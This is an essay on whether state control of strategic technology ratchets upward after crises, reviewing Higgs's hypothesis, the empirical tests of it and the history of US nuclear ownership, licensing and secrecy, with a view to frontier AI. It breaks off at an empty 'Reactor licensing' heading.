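# Does state control of strategic technology only grow? The ratchet hypothesis, its counterexamples and frontier AI

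## What the ratchet hypothesis says

According to the ratchet hypothesis, a government takes on new powers in a war or depression and gives back only some of them when the emergency ends, so each crisis leaves the state with more control than it had before. The name comes from the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which draws on the history of the United States since the 1890s.

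Higgs wrote about American government as a whole. A narrower question is whether the pattern holds for technologies that a state regards as vital to its security or power, such as nuclear energy, encryption and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). American history has evidence for both answers. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the owner of all fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) in the country. At the start of 1985 the government closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set air fares since 1938. Forecasters who use this history to predict government control of AI have to work out which case is the better guide, or under what conditions each one is.

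### Higgs's five stages

Higgs divides a crisis into five stages, which are easier to tell apart with a made-up number. Suppose we could score a government's control over the economy on a single scale, and the score before the crisis is 10.

Higgs calls the period before the emergency precrisis normality. Control already exists and is slowly growing for reasons unrelated to any crisis. In the second stage, expansion, people demand that the government act, and the score climbs quickly to 30. The 2012 edition of *Crisis and Leviathan* dates the start of this stage in the Second World War to well before Pearl Harbor. In September 1940, Congress enacted the country's first peacetime draft and allowed the president to requisition supplies from private firms. In the third stage, maturity, control stays near its peak. In April 1943, for example, a presidential order put virtually all American wages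 and prices under federal control for the rest of the war.

Real retrenchment follows once the danger has passed. American officials dismantled much of the wartime apparatus soon after 1945, and on the made-up scale the score falls from 30 to 18. In the last stage, postcrisis normality, slow growth resumes from 18. The United States came out of the war with a far more effective income tax, committed the federal government to managing the economy in the Employment Act of 1946, and passed a new draft law in 1948.

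Retrenchment in this example undoes 12 of the 20 points that the crisis added. The outcome is both a 40 per cent cut from the peak and an 80 per cent rise on the starting point. Higgs's own test instead compares control after the crisis with the path it would have followed without one, as Christopher Coyne explains in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* (2024). If slow growth would have raised the score from 10 to 12 anyway, the ratchet is 6 points, but if it would have raised the score to 18, there is no ratchet.

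Higgs also requires that the two paths stay apart, at least until another crisis arrives. Suppose that the score froze at 18 while the no-crisis path grew from 12 by 2 per cent a year. The paths would meet after a little more than 20 years, and the crisis would only have brought forward growth that was coming anyway. However, nobody ever observes the no-crisis path. Higgs raised the possibility that ordinary growth would have weakened without crises to break down resistance to it. If so, the no-crisis path is lower than in a simple projection, and the ratchet is larger.

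Not every emergency starts the process. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18 per cent and unemployed men marched on Washington to demand federal relief. President Grover Cleveland refused because he believed the Constitution left relief to local governments and private charity. Higgs treats the refusal as evidence that a crisis expands government only where prevailing beliefs allow it. In his account, the ratchet began to operate fully in the Progressive Era, the period of reform at the start of the twentieth century.

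### Three versions of the claim

Popular retellings tend to state the hypothesis more strongly than Higgs did. According to Mises Wire's *The "Ratchet Effect"*, an article from a libertarian institute, government shrinks after a crisis "but never to the same level as before", whereas Higgs wrote "usually". In a post for the Independent Institute, *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complained of economists who rejected the idea because it did not fit every country in every period, as though a hypothesis had to be "a flawless law of history". It helps to separate three versions of the hypothesis, because a fact that refutes one may not refute another.

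The strong version is that control of a strategic technology never falls. One clear loosening, meaning a lasting reduction in one kind of control whatever happens to the others, refutes it. The fall from 30 to 18 on the made-up scale is enough. A defender might reply that control had only changed its form, with licensing replacing public ownership, and that the total had not dropped. To support this, the defender would need a common scale for ownership and licensing, and nobody has one outside invented examples like the one above. It therefore makes sense to test the strong version one kind of control at a time.

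Under the net version, control falls after a crisis but stays above its pre-crisis level. This is the closest of the three versions to what Higgs argued. Because it allows for some retrenchment, loosening alone is not evidence against it. A counterexample would be a technology over which control rose in an emergency and later returned to its earlier level or below, meaning a score back at 10 or, by Higgs's stricter test, back on the no-crisis path. One such case would disprove the net version as a universal rule, but it would take many to disprove the claim that control usually stays higher.

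The net version has two practical problems. First, the result can depend on when control is measured. A check two years after a war and one forty years after it can give opposite answers, so investigators who pick the date afterwards can choose one that gives the answer they want. Second, the starting level of control can be zero. There was no nuclear industry to control before the Second World War, so any surviving rule, however slight, confirms the net version. Much the same is true of the most advanced AI. For a technology as new as the crisis, it is more informative to ask how far control has fallen from its peak.

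The reserve-power version concerns the law more than daily practice. The government withdraws its rules but keeps the legal power to bring them back. Enforced control might return to 10 while existing statutes let officials restore it to 30 without a new vote in the legislature. Higgs offers support for this, noting that once constitutional barriers come down in a crisis, the precedent gives government more room to expand in later, calmer years. In *Government Growth*, an encyclopedia entry, Higgs also observes that wartime powers tended to become "lodged in the statute books", in court rulings and in administrative decisions.

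Refuting the reserve-power version requires a case in which a legislature repealed a power or a court voided it, and no other law gave officials an equivalent. A power that remains in law but goes unused is not enough. "Reserve power" must also mean authority that officials already hold. If it included powers that a legislature could grant later, the version could never be false, because a legislature can always pass another law. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency of the 1930s, therefore doesn't count as reserve power. It was modeled on the War Finance Corporation from the First World War, and that precedent plainly helped, but Congress still had to pass a new act to create it.

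### Strategic technologies and the kinds of control

A strategic technology here means one that a government treats as important to national security or national power. This definition depends on what officials do and believe, so a technology can become strategic and later stop being strategic. If defenders of the strong version could respond to any loosening of controls by saying that the technology was no longer strategic, no loosening could count against their claim. Classifying a technology by how the government regarded it when it imposed the controls avoids this problem.

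"Control" is also too broad a word to test. It covers at least six arrangements, and a government can tighten one while it relaxes another:

- Ownership: the state holds the technology or runs the service itself, as the British Post Office ran most of the country's telephones until 1981.
- Entry and price rules: a regulator decides who may sell and at what price, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for American airlines.
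- Operating or release licences: a firm needs permission before it runs a plant or releases a product, as the operator of an American nuclear power station does.
- Export limits: a firm needs permission to send an item or knowledge abroad, as American sellers of strong encryption did for most of the 1990s.
- Secrecy: the law forbids people to share certain knowledge, as American law does with the design of nuclear weapons.
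- Pressure through contracts: the government attaches conditions to what it buys, as the US Defense Department does when it makes suppliers meet its cybersecurity standards.

Most statistical work on the growth of government measures spending, usually as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), rather than any of these, because spending figures exist for many countries and years. Total spending is close to useless as a measure of control over one technology. Higgs gives American government spending as 31.4 per cent of GDP in 1980 and 32.8 per cent in 1990. The airline regulator closed between those years, a change that cannot be seen in the totals.

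Higgs separates the scale of government, meaning the resources it uses, from the scope of its authority, and the two can move in opposite directions. A government that needs soldiers can pay enough to attract volunteers, or it can draft them and pay less. The draft looks cheaper in the budget but extends the government's power far more. Coyne makes the related point that an agency with a small budget can have wide powers. A few hundred officials who decide which firms may export a product cost the treasury very little, while the firms bear most of the burden through lost sales and paperwork.

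Spending can also lag far behind authority. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately increased the power and scope of the federal government, but Higgs estimates that the pension system took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending. An economist looking only at 1940 budgets would have missed one of the largest extensions of federal authority in US history.

Even the budget for a single technology can be a misleading measure of state control. A government that stops making something and starts buying it from private firms may spend more on it than before while owning less of it. Counts of physical things can mislead too. In *The Nuclear Ratchet* (2025), Coyne and Abigail Hall apply Higgs's model to American nuclear weapons and try to explain why the arsenal shrank as well as why it grew. A smaller arsenal is a real retrenchment in scale, but the government has not necessarily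 given up any control, since it can retire thousands of warheads and still own every one that remains, along with the secrets of how to build them. Evidence about control has to come from laws, licences and the powers of agencies, which are harder to count and leave more room for judgement.

### Export licences and AI models

Much of the argument over AI concerns export controls, which are rules that require a government licence before an item or knowledge goes to a foreign country or person. To make a controlled sale, a company applies to the responsible agency and states what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. The agency can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles most goods with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department handles arms. Most exports need no specific licence. Whether one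 does depends on the item, destination, buyer and use.

The rules also cover blueprints, technical instructions and some software, because knowledge can cross a border without a physical shipment. They apply inside the country too. If an American chip company shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a foreign national, the law treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's home country, even if it happens in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The company may need a licence before the engineer can start work on the project, although permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status or asylum are exempt. Export rules therefore partly determine who may work on a technology at home. Published research and other information that anyone can freely obtain generally fall outside these rules.

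A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 can therefore be unremarkable three years later, and a rule that fixes the threshold at a set amount of computing power will drift away from the frontier unless officials keep revising it.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to an input. A developer that keeps its weights private can offer the model through a website, watch how customers use it and cut off access. Meta instead published the weights of Llama 2 for download in 2023. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it on their own machines, whatever the developer or a government later decides.

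## Why control outlasts a crisis, and what spending data show

Higgs's five stages describe the course of a crisis but don't explain why retrenchment stops partway. He attributes the incomplete retrenchment to a chain of events: people demand action, lawmakers grant a power, an agency forms and gains clients, courts accept the arrangement, and public opinion adjusts to it. The chain can break at any point, and sometimes it has.

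### From emergency to permanent power

In an emergency, people ask for more government control only if they think it is proper and will help. Cleveland could refuse federal relief in the 1890s because his refusal fit prevailing beliefs. People can also ask for less control. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American federal and state governments relaxed some regulations. Many states, for example, let doctors with out-of-state licences treat their residents. A post on Econlib (2020) argued that this relaxation made the pandemic different in kind from the world wars and the Great Depression.

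The powers lawmakers grant in a crisis may have no end date. Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for obstructing recruitment. The act remained law after the armistice, according to Higgs's *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999), an article for FEE, a libertarian foundation. Officials used it in the Second World War to bar scores of newspapers from the mail. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 also survived, and Franklin Roosevelt invoked it in March 1933 to close the country's banks during a financial panic.

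An expiry date can keep a power from outlasting a crisis because the power's supporters need a majority to renew it, whereas opponents would otherwise need a majority to repeal it. The wartime law on price controls ran out at the end of June 1946 after President Harry Truman vetoed a weakened renewal. Congress revived the controls within weeks, but Truman lifted most of them that November. Expiry dates don't always end a power, though. Congress repeatedly extended the 1948 draft law, and conscription lasted another 25 years.

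Closing an agency is often easier than ending its powers. The United States mobilized for the First World War through more than 5,000 boards, committees and other bodies. By the end of 1920 it had scrapped most of this apparatus, including the War Industries Board and the Railroad Administration. Some of the powers survived because they had moved to permanent departments such as State, Labor and Treasury. After the Second World War, controls on international trade similarly moved from the Foreign Economic Administration to the State Department. The closure of an emergency agency is therefore weak evidence that control has ended.

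*The "Ratchet Effect" in the Growth of Government* (Tejera, Veron and Futerman, 2020) summarises Higgs's argument that private lobbies and public employees both work to keep what they gained in a crisis, while the people who pay rarely notice their share of the cost. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar a year and brings 100 firms three million dollars each. The firms will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, and hardly anyone will bother to oppose it.

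The balance shifts when the costs fall on a few large companies, which can afford lobbyists of their own. *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015) contrasts Higgs's account with that of the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1982 that wars can dislodge interest groups and so open the way to market reforms.

Courts can uphold an emergency power, which sets a precedent, or strike it down. The Supreme Court upheld the restrictions on speech that Congress had imposed during the First World War, and they became a model for later ones. In the Second World War the government seized more than 60 industrial facilities, most of them during labour disputes. But when Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Court ruled in 1952 that he could not do so unless Congress authorised it. The ruling took away a power that presidents had come to treat as theirs.

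Higgs gives most weight to opinion, because it shapes how people respond to the next emergency. Many officials who ran the controls of 1917 and 1918 came to believe that those controls had won the war. Fifteen years later the Roosevelt administration used the controls as models for fighting the Depression. In a post for the Independent Institute, Higgs cites the historian Godfrey Hodgson on the lawyers and academics who served in government during the Second World War, returned to private life with the contacts and beliefs they had formed there, and influenced American foreign and defence policy for decades.

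Attitudes can shift quickly in a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet*, by Hanke and Higgs, cited a poll in which only 37 per cent of respondents agreed that a few big interests run the government, the lowest share since 1966. Trust in government faded within a few years, but the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, still exists. A government may need public support to create an agency but not to keep it. Occasionally, public opposition becomes strong enough to end a power. A wartime ban on alcohol led to the Eighteenth Amendment, which wrote Prohibition into the Constitution, but by 1933 enough Americans opposed it for the states to ratify its repeal.

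### Wartime taxes and the displacement effect

An older theory reaches a similar conclusion by way of taxes. The British economists Peacock and Wiseman (1961) described a "pattern of displacement" in *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories*, a chapter of their book on British public spending. They meant that spending had moved along a series of plateaus, each higher than the one before, with peaks between them in times of war and preparation for war.

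They reasoned that governments usually want to spend more than voters will let them collect. Suppose voters tolerate taxes of 10 per cent of national income, and the government wants a pension scheme that would cost another 5 per cent but can't raise the money in peacetime. A war then pushes taxes up to 25 per cent, and people put up with it. When peace returns, taxes of 15 per cent no longer seem outrageous, so the government cuts them only to that level and pays for the pensions it already wanted.

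American figures after 1945 roughly fit the ratchet pattern. Higgs reports that inflation-adjusted federal tax collections in the late 1940s averaged four times those of the late 1930s, and that federal spending rose from 10 per cent of national product in 1939 to 15 per cent in 1949. But the Cold War had begun by then, so part of the increase paid for a new emergency. According to Perlego's *Public Expenditure*, a collection of textbook extracts, displacement seems to have occurred briefly in Britain and West Germany after the world wars, and less strongly in the United States.

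Both theories predict that government will be larger after a war. Peacock and Wiseman look for the change in how much tax voters will tolerate, while Higgs looks for it in laws, institutions and beliefs about what government may do. If wartime licensing rules outlived a war, Higgs would count that as a ratchet even if taxes fell back to their prewar level, but displacement theory doesn't cover such rules. Spending could also stay high without the controls, if a government abolished them all but kept its wartime taxes and spent the money on pensions.

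Later economists extended the idea from wars to ordinary recessions. Richard Bird argued in the early 1970s that spending plans adjust slowly when national income falls, so each downturn raises the government's share. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner blamed elected politicians, who readily run deficits in bad years but seldom run matching surpluses in good ones. Most statistical studies of "the ratchet effect" test these recession theories.

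### Tests on spending and regulation

*The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) uses the longest run of data, covering government spending as a share of GDP in Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and in the United Kingdom from 1830 to 2006. To look for displacement, Durevall and Henrekson plotted the share against its previous peak and checked for sharp rises that never reversed. To look for a recession ratchet, they estimated how the share responds when income per person is above and below its trend. A ratchet requires the share to rise more in bad times than it falls in good ones. If every recession added two percentage points and every boom removed one, the share would climb by one point per cycle with no other cause.

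In Sweden, government spending as a share of GDP declined during the first half of the nineteenth century, stayed level for about thirty years and grew slowly from 1880 to 1913. The First World War left it at a higher level, although Sweden did not fight. After the Second World War it rose so fast through the 1950s and 1960s that any effect of the war can't be distinguished from the general growth. It peaked during economic crises in 1982 and 1993 and fell after each. Durevall and Henrekson found no statistically significant difference between good and bad times in any period of Swedish history.

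British spending also jumped in the First World War and stayed up. Spending after the Second World War looks displaced only if the rising trend is ignored. The regressions show a significant ratchet between the wars, when spending responded strongly to bad times and hardly at all to good ones, but the sample is very small. From 1948 to 1984, an asymmetry between good and bad times accounts for about 10 percentage points of growth in the spending share, or 70 per cent of the total. However, this growth came from spending that rose quickly in good times, whereas the recession theories predict that it comes from bad times.

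Durevall and Henrekson conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth. Before the 1970s, spending often followed income. This fits Wagner's Law, a nineteenth-century proposition that the state's share of the economy rises as a country grows richer, though the law fails for the early nineteenth century and needs a correction for the age of the population in recent decades. Their regressions are better evidence against Bird, Buchanan and Wagner than against Higgs, because the crises Higgs had in mind were wars and depressions, not every dip in the business cycle. Their plots bear more directly on his claim, but in both countries they show a lasting jump after one world war and no clear one after the other, which is too little evidence to establish a rule.

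Brian Goff did find in 1998 that shocks to American government spending between 1889 and 1995 tended to last, especially after 1930. Durevall and Henrekson object that lasting shocks do not by themselves make government grow, because cuts could last just as long as increases. Government grows only if increases are larger or more frequent than cuts, which Goff did not test. Zvi Hercowitz and Michel Strawczynski looked for such an asymmetry in a panel of rich countries from 1974 to 1998 and estimated that it had added about 2 per cent of GDP to government spending.

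Tejera and colleagues applied the same model to Argentina for 1961 to 2009. They tested whether the change in the spending share depended on growth in above-average years and, separately, on growth in below-average years. Neither effect was significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the effect of below-average years was significant at 10 per cent. They conclude that the data do not support the hypothesis for Argentina.

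Argentine government spending rose from 26 per cent of GDP in 1961 to almost 31 per cent in 1981, then fell to 22 per cent by 1991. In the collapse of 2002, GDP fell by 11 per cent and government spending by 38 per cent, so the crisis shrank the state. By 2009 spending had reached almost 38 per cent of GDP, so whether a study finds net growth depends on the year it ends. With fewer than fifty annual observations, the test could also have missed a modest ratchet. Tejera and colleagues add that they examined only numbers, and that a study of laws and institutions might still support Higgs.

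O'Reilly and Powell examined all wars from 1965 to 2010, comparing many countries and measuring regulation as well as spending. They found that wars permanently expand the scope of regulation but have no systematic effect on the size of government. This is close to what Higgs would predict, and it suggests that the Swedish and British spending results may not show whether control persists.

Results for financial crises are less favourable to him. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, followed 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found that the effects of crises on government over five and ten years were mostly insignificant, though inflation and currency crises led to less regulation. The working paper, Bologna and Young (2014), instead emphasised that banking crises went with smaller government and foreign debt crises with larger government. This change in emphasis between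 versions of one study suggests that findings for particular types of crisis are fragile.

Which party holds office may explain some of the mixed evidence. *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2017), a working paper on 68 countries between 1975 and 2010, reports that left-wing governments expanded spending and regulation after economic crises, while right-wing governments mostly did not. The expansion lasted because right-wing governments did not reverse it when they returned to power. Fidrmuc and Mayes, in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, found little evidence that crises in general produce reform, although right-wing governments tended to preside over freer economies after high inflation. Both results fit Higgs's view that a crisis affects government through beliefs, and they count against any version of the ratchet hypothesis in which crises expand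 government automatically.

### Sweden, property law and the replies

In the best-known objection, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a relatively mild depression, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world as a share of its economy. He added that many Western states were already growing before 1914, and that government also grew a great deal in the 1970s, after the fairly calm and prosperous 1960s.

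Bryan Caplan, another economist, had once found this argument decisive. In a post on Econlib (2014), he reported that Swedish government spending rose by 25 percentage points of national product during the Second World War, compared with 35 points in the United States. Sweden spent almost as much on staying out of the war as other countries spent on fighting it. Cowen replied in the comments that the surge left Sweden on its earlier trend, which contradicts Higgs. Caplan answered that the trend itself had steepened in the 1930s and that only part of the wartime increase had gone away. The chart supports either reading, depending on where the trend line starts.

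Caplan's figures show that Sweden had a wartime crisis, but not that the crisis built the Swedish welfare state. Most of the growth in spending came in the roughly 35 years of peace after 1945, when income was rising fast. In Durevall and Henrekson's plots, that growth is large enough to obscure any sign of a lasting wartime jump. Cowen's argument is therefore stronger on spending.

In extracts from the same critique on Econlib (2012), Cowen also suggested that ideology partly reflects wider social conditions, so a change of ideas itself needs explaining. Cowen (2021), in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government*, offers a rival explanation, attributing much of the growth of the state to technology. Large organisations need communications and coordination that became possible only in the late nineteenth century, and big government was one result. Even in a crisis, a government without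 telegraphs, railways and filing systems could hardly have rationed petrol or taxed 50 million incomes.

The two explanations can both be true, since technology may limit how large a state can become while crises affect when it expands. Hall and Yonk (2025) take this view in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, their introduction to a symposium in *The Independent Review*, a journal with which Higgs has long been associated, saying that his framework leaves room for other causes of growth. This answers Cowen but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If growth after a crisis supports it and growth without a crisis is attributed to another cause, only cases where control rose in a crisis and then fully receded can count against it.

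Warren Samuels, an economist who studied the relation between law and markets, made the more basic complaint that Higgs wrote from a particular ideological view of law and the economy, misunderstood the scope of government control and neglected alternative explanations. Samuels held that government is always present in a market because it decides whose interests the law will protect. His earlier work discussed a Virginia law that let officials order the felling of cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to apple orchards. Although such an order looks like intervention, the state's property law would otherwise have protected the cedar owners while the orchard owners lost their trees.

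On Samuels's view, "more government" and "less government" are often misleading labels for a change in who benefits. This is relevant to technology, where a private company's position may depend on patents that the state grants and enforces. But it does not refute the ratchet hypothesis, because one can track whether a firm needs official permission to export a machine over time without deciding whether property law is also a form of control. Samuels's argument is a stronger objection to claims about the total amount of government, because any such total depends on what one chooses to count.

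The 2025 symposium mostly extends Higgs's model to new cases rather than testing it against rival models. *The Nuclear Ratchet* adds "compounded" crises, in which a second emergency arrives on top of the first, as the Soviet bomb followed the threat from Nazi Germany. Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm apply the ratchet to relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. Each country's expansion becomes a crisis for the other, which leaves little time for either to retrench. Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March study Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme that joined six developers with seven government bodies. They argue that federal vaccine funding continued after the emergency ended and public demand had dropped sharply, but a few years of continued funding is at best early evidence of a ratchet.

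Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, questions the assumption, shared by Higgs's critics and many of his followers, that crises originate outside politics. According to Novak, crises are partly a product of politics, and political actors combine self-interest with moral argument to keep the privileges a crisis gave them. A vaccine maker, for example, can defend a subsidy both because it profits and because the subsidy protects the vulnerable. If Novak is right, a regression that treats crises as outside shocks mistakes part of the process for its cause. But the idea needs a limit, because if any problem becomes a crisis once someone succeeds in calling it one, a crisis will precede almost every expansion of government and the ratchet hypothesis will be impossible to disprove.

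Better spending data would not settle whether control over a particular technology ratchets. Economists who go beyond spending often use indices of economic freedom, which score a country's rules on credit, labour and business as a whole. A government could license every nuclear reactor, or drop every limit on encryption exports, and barely change its score. O'Reilly and Powell's result on regulation comes nearest to Higgs's claim, but it is an average over whole economies, so it could hold even if one technology escaped control after a war. The Argentine result is just as compatible with strict control of a single industry. Unused powers are even harder to detect. Between the end of the First World War and March 1933, the Trading with the Enemy Act cost almost nothing to keep, and no spending series from those years would have shown that a president could use it to close every bank in the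 country.

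## Nuclear technology: ownership given up, licensing and secrecy kept

Nuclear energy's reputation as the technology over which states never relax control is accurate for secrecy and weapons but not for civilian fuel, where United States law went from forbidding private ownership to requiring it. The United States government built the industry in secret during the Second World War, took legal possession of it afterwards and still decides who may run a reactor. Writers on AI policy often draw lessons from this history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so.

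### What Congress took in 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the wartime bomb project from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC became the owner of all fissile material in the country, and previous owners received compensation. A hospital or laboratory could keep some with the AEC's permission.

The AEC also owned every plant that could produce the material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private firms could run its plants only as contractors, under frequent inspection. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell what they mined. Congress revoked existing patents on the production of fissile material and its use in weapons, again with compensation, and made private work on nuclear weapons a crime unless the AEC authorised it.

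In principle a company could apply for a licence to use atomic energy. But no licence could cover an activity that produced fissile material, and a uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs. A private power station was therefore nearly impossible.

The secrecy rules went furthest. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides to make it secret, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret", as lawyers call it. The AEC could release whatever it judged safe to publish. A physicist who works out a new bomb design at home, with no government contract and no access to secret files, has created restricted data. Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United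 States carried a maximum penalty of death.

Legal control of nuclear technology peaked with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after the war ended, while Congress and the president were dismantling most other wartime controls. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), Walker and Wellock, historians at the federal nuclear regulator, link the act to rising tension with the Soviet Union and say it created a "virtual Government monopoly". On this account, the act was as much a part of the Cold War's expansion stage as of the aftermath of the Second World War. Congress wrote in the act's opening section that any legislation on the subject would need revision from time to time.

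### Private reactors and private fuel

The first large revision came after eight years, and the Cold War was again the main reason. American officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would be first to offer the world civilian nuclear power. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the AEC, warned that if the Soviet Union won the "nuclear power race", countries short of energy would drift towards it. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. At congressional hearings that year, company spokesmen complained that they could make no progress without access to technical data.

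The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence and opened much of the technical information to them. By 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had declassified most of its literature on reactors. Licensing had two steps. A company submitted a safety analysis and received a construction permit if the AEC accepted it. Once the plant was complete and met the safety requirements, the company received a licence to load fuel and operate. The construction permit did not require final technical data, because the technology was new and the AEC wanted companies to try different designs.

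Few utilities rushed to build nuclear plants, because they would cost far more than coal plants and nobody expected quick profits. By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build, which surprised the AEC but disappointed Democrats in Congress. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the AEC itself build six pilot plants, each of a different design. Congress narrowly rejected the bill. If a few votes had gone the other way, the federal government might have ended up owning a fleet of power stations under a law meant to bring in private owners.

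The government still owned the fuel. It lent fissile material to reactor operators and waived the charge for seven years for companies in its demonstration programme. Congress ended this arrangement with the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 ("special nuclear material" is the later legal term for fissile material). In his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), President Lyndon Johnson said that compulsory federal ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and that the new law would meet the needs of private enterprise. He credited Senator John Pastore, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, and praised Holifield, who had wanted the government to build reactors eight years earlier.

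According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress deleted from the statute its finding that federal title to all this material was essential to national defence. It also ended any title the government held solely because of the old rule, but the government kept title to its own stocks. Lenders could now take a lien on a utility's fuel, as they already could on its plant. Private ownership of power reactor fuel became compulsory after a transition period that ended in June 1973.

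The last operative section of the 1964 act states that nothing in it reduces the government's authority to regulate the material. A utility that bought its own fuel still needed a licence to hold it and had to follow federal rules on safety and security. The government gave up owning and lending the material, along with the financial risk, but continued to regulate it.

### The sale of the enrichment business

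Federal ownership lasted longer in enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent, and most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent. Enriching uranium much further makes material for bombs. The 1964 act let the AEC enrich uranium for customers at home and abroad, and it remained the only American supplier.

Foreign competition undermined that business. European enrichers with mixed public and private ownership charged less and cut the American share of the world market from near monopoly to about a third, according to Government Executive (1997), a magazine for federal managers. By 1990 Congress was worried that American utilities were turning to foreign suppliers and began to consider a sale. A report from the investment bank Smith Barney, which estimated that a sale could raise more than $5 billion, greatly increased support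 for the idea. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had for years wanted the operation run more like a business, according to its report *Uranium Enrichment* (1995).

Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) in 1992, and it took over the enrichment business from the Energy Department in 1993 as a government-owned corporation. Congress authorised a sale in 1996, and the government sold its shares to the public in July 1998. GAO reported proceeds of about $1.9 billion, $800 million above the estimate at the time but far below Smith Barney's figure.

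The U.S. Code required the sale to provide for the company's long-term viability, a reliable domestic supply and the continued operation of the enrichment plants. The Energy Department owned the plants, so investors bought the business without them. President Bill Clinton set up a committee of officials to oversee enrichment after the sale.

USEC's shares lost more than 60 per cent of their value by October 2000, according to GAO's *U.S. Purchase of Russian Uranium*. The company stopped enriching uranium in May 2013. The Energy Department had considered it the only enricher whose product could be used to make tritium, a form of hydrogen in nuclear warheads that decays and needs regular replacement. USEC went through bankruptcy and became Centrus Energy. Senator Markey's office objected that the department went on subsidising a bankrupt company worth about $17 million.

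Federal money has since returned on a larger scale. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion in enrichment orders over ten years, split equally among General Matter, Orano Federal Services and American Centrifuge Operating, a Centrus subsidiary. The aim was to reduce dependence on Russian uranium (Reuters, *US awards $2.7bn worth of orders to boost uranium enrichment*, 2026). Centrus signed its $900 million order by early July (Patel, *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract*, 2026). General Matter plans to build on federal land at Paducah, Kentucky, the site of USEC's last working plant.

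These orders give the government influence through contracts, since the companies receive the money only as they reach agreed milestones, but they do not make it an owner again. Government ownership has begun to return elsewhere in the industry. *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the government's partnership with the reactor maker includes an equity stake. World Nuclear News reported in June 2026 that the Energy Department has also made a conditional commitment to lend $17.5 billion for parts for up to ten Westinghouse reactors. A stake in one company is far from the monopoly of 1946, but it is a step back towards federal ownership after the government spent four decades giving it up.

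### Secrecy and weapons

After 1954, the AEC released most of what it knew about power reactors, removing much of the information from the restricted data category. But the category survived, and the 1954 act kept the criminal penalties for disclosure and allowed the government to seek a court order against anyone about to break the law.

The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The case tested the born-secret rule directly because the government was claiming control over what a private citizen had worked out for himself.

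American courts almost never allow prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March and a longer one later that month. He concluded that the government had met the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act and had shown a threat of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a test that two justices had proposed in the Pentagon Papers case. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate, and feared that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation.

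The magazine appealed, but other publications printed the details before the higher court ruled, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court has decided whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret from birth. The statute stayed in force, although it had failed to keep the information secret.

The ban on private weapons work has met no comparable challenge. Its successor in the U.S. Code still reserves nuclear weapons to the government and those it authorises. Private contractors run American weapons laboratories on the government's behalf, much as contractors ran the AEC's plants in 1946. Nobody had a commercial reason to own nuclear weapons, whereas utilities and reactor makers lobbied for access to reactors and reactor data, and Johnson presented the fuel law as a response to what private enterprise wanted.

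### Reactor licensing

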